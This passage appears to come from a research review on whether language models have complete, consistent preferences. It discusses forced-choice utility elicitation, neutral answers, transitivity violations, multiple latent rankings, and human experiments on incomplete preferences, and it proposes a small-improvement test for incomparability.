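The rates are also hard to interpret because the question was which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. One outcome was saving a child from a terminal illness, which implies a world where a child was dying. A model's answer may partly reflect such implications.

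### When models do not have to choose

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the results depended on how they asked. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and the phrasing, and placed the questions after long passages of computer code. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed similar throughout. However, the models still had to pick one of two options in every version.

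*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in different countries. GPT-4o valued them equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. On a four-point scale without the midpoint, it ranked the countries, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked about their preferences. Between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral. A forced choice would have turned all of these into a preference for one side.

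Neutral answers are difficult to interpret too. "Depends" could mean that the model cannot compare the options, that the question lacks detail, or that developers trained the model to avoid taking sides on sensitive subjects. So GPT-4o's neutral answers do not prove that the forced-choice ranking is false, but they do show that it depends on whether the test allows a neutral answer.

### One ranking or several

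*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the forced-choice method with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, on religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the left-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst case. But the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, because preferred outcomes failed to work as incentives. A function that predicts a model's answers about outcomes may therefore be of little use for predicting what the model will do to bring them about.

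A good average fit can also hide a pattern in the errors. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to choose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The models compared every pair of the 50 items in each task.

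The researchers tested a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model chooses *x* over *y* 60% of the time and *y* over *z* 70% of the time. If it has one ranking and the same kind of independent noise affects every item, it should choose *x* over *z* at least 70% of the time. Nearly every combination of model and task broke this condition by more than chance would explain. The violations remained when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options fixed.

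This does not quite refute the model in *Utility Engineering*, which can break the condition because it allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. But the model cannot produce a cycle of majority choices, because the outcome with the higher mean utility always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues report such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

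They propose that each model has several rankings and uses one at random for each answer. On the car dilemmas, they inferred from 1 ranking for Gemma 4 31B to nearly 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. A fit with several rankings usually predicted held-out choices at least as well as a fit with one.

A model can give several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, although a city's population does not depend on values. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared between similar items could produce some of the same patterns. The models they tested are also much smaller than the largest ones in *Utility Engineering*, where cycles were rare.

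A related problem arises when a language model estimates someone else's exchange rates. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines systems that turn a person's description of their preferences into numbers. It tests whether one stable utility function, measured in dollars, can reproduce the model's average judgements, and finds that the judgements are inconsistent.

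Neither *Utility Engineering* nor the study by Chawla and colleagues tests the conflicts that matter most for a system trained on several objectives. We can't infer how much helpfulness a model would give up to avoid a small risk of harm from its stable ranking of kayaks, policies and asteroids. A more direct test would use requests on which two of the developer's principles conflict, and vary the stakes on each side.

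### What a forced choice cannot show

A model that must answer "A" or "B" will produce an answer even if it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. Researchers who report that a model's preferences are complete are therefore measuring something other than completeness.

Mazeika and colleagues use confidence, meaning how consistently a model picks the same outcome, as a stand-in for completeness. But an agent that was indifferent between all outcomes would score very low despite having complete preferences, and an agent that could not compare two outcomes would score high if it always chose between them alphabetically. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures completeness as the probability that a model answers with one of the options offered. This checks whether the model follows instructions, which the experiment requires, but not whether it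 can compare the options.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits one shared utility function to a range of economic choices. It assumes that a language model usually favours options with higher utility, with some randomness, and occasionally picks entirely at random. If the language model had no exchange rate for some pairs of options, this method would still estimate one and attribute the erratic choices to randomness.

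### How often people's preferences are incomplete

Experiments with people show how much incompleteness in preferences a forced choice can hide. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked more than 1,300 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it was not. Participants could say that they were indifferent or did not know which gamble they preferred.

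In the main group, 39% of people said at least once that they did not know, but this happened in only about 3% of all comparisons. With more complex gambles, 76% said so at least once. When the same people had to choose, their choices violated transitivity far more often. Incompleteness and indifference could explain about a third of these violations.

The fit for the seven newer language models is compatible with at least this much incompleteness. On pairs that a model could not compare, a fitted utility function would predict about half the choices correctly, so an error rate of 5.6% allows for up to about 11% of such pairs, nearly four times the human figure. But most of the errors could equally be noise. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choices probably approximate people's tastes fairly well in simple experiments.

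Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, directly compared models of complete and incomplete preferences. They let 154 people choose headsets from 26 menus or pay a small cost to put off the choice. Complete preferences best explained the choices of 71% of them, and incomplete preferences best explained those of the other 29%. Among the 54 people who put off at least one choice, incomplete preferences better explained the choices of 81%. In a separate group that had to choose every time, the share of people whose choices were fully consistent was 14 percentage points lower than in the group that could put off choosing.

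In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2026), Gerasimou let people select more than one option from each of 50 menus. Utility maximisation best explained the choices of 33% of participants and incomplete preferences those of 22%, while none of the models explained the rest well. An earlier draft, *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), describes 282 participants choosing among pairs of gift cards.

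A person who puts off a choice may simply dislike deciding, so the delay alone doesn't show that their preferences are incomplete. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) address this problem by identifying choices that broad classes of complete preferences cannot explain. They found many such choices among those that violated expected utility theory, so incompleteness in people is unlikely to result only from giving them the option to defer.

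### A test with small improvements

The small-improvement argument suggests a similar test for AI systems, and *Utility Engineering* reports one close to it. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. At $10,000 it always chose the money, and at $1,000 it always chose the car.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was indifferent between $3,000 and the car, and expressed this by answering "A" both times. Across many models, counting such answers as indifference improved the fit. But a model that could not compare the two options might answer the same way, and a large enough change would settle its choice too, as it would for the delivery robot.

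Raising the amount from $3,000 to $3,010 would be more informative. A model that was exactly indifferent should now choose the money in both orders. A model that could not compare the options should keep answering "A", even though it would choose $3,010 over $3,000. The researchers could then raise the amount further in steps to find how wide the gap is.

No one is known to have run this test on a language model. The grid-world agents that Thornley and colleagues trained are a different case, because the researchers deliberately gave them preference gaps.

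A noisy utility function can produce the same test results as incomparability. Suppose the fitted mean is 0 for both $3,000 and the car, and 0.1 for $3,010. If the standard deviation is 0.02 for each sum of money and 1 for the car, the Thurstonian model predicts that $3,010 will be chosen over $3,000 more than 99.9% of the time but over the car only 54% of the time. The researchers should therefore also test a slightly improved car, such as one with a full tank of petrol. If the AI reliably prefers the improved car to the original, the car's utility cannot be that noisy, and at least one of the two improvements should clearly shift the choice between car and money.

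A model that uses several rankings is harder to rule out. If half of its rankings put the car above both sums of money and half put it below both, it will choose the car half the time in either comparison, just as a model that picked at random between incomparable options would. Gerasimou's method could separate the two, because it lets the chooser name every acceptable option:

| Preferences | Acceptable from $3,000 and the car | Acceptable once $3,010 is added |
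|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Both | $3,010 only |
| Several rankings, one used at a time | The money or the car | $3,010 or the car |
| Cannot compare money with the car | Both | Both $3,010 and the car |

Asking a model whether it can compare two options may not reveal whether it can. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a description of someone's preferences that left two bundles of goods unranked. The models almost never gave the correct answer, which was that nobody could tell which bundle the person preferred. In one part of the study, two models correctly answered every matched question in which the description did determine the answer. These questions were about other people's preferences, but a model that cannot recognise a gap in those may also fail to report one in its own.

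Language models are easier to test than people in one respect, because researchers can choose the menus and repeat them as often as they like. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025) show in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* that when researchers cannot choose the menus, checking whether choices fit an incomplete preference becomes computationally hard and may even take infinitely many observations. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) similarly notes that tests of choice axioms in general need no human feedback or correct answers. It also warns that a model could pass all of them and still behave badly, because both its beliefs and its utility function could be terrible.
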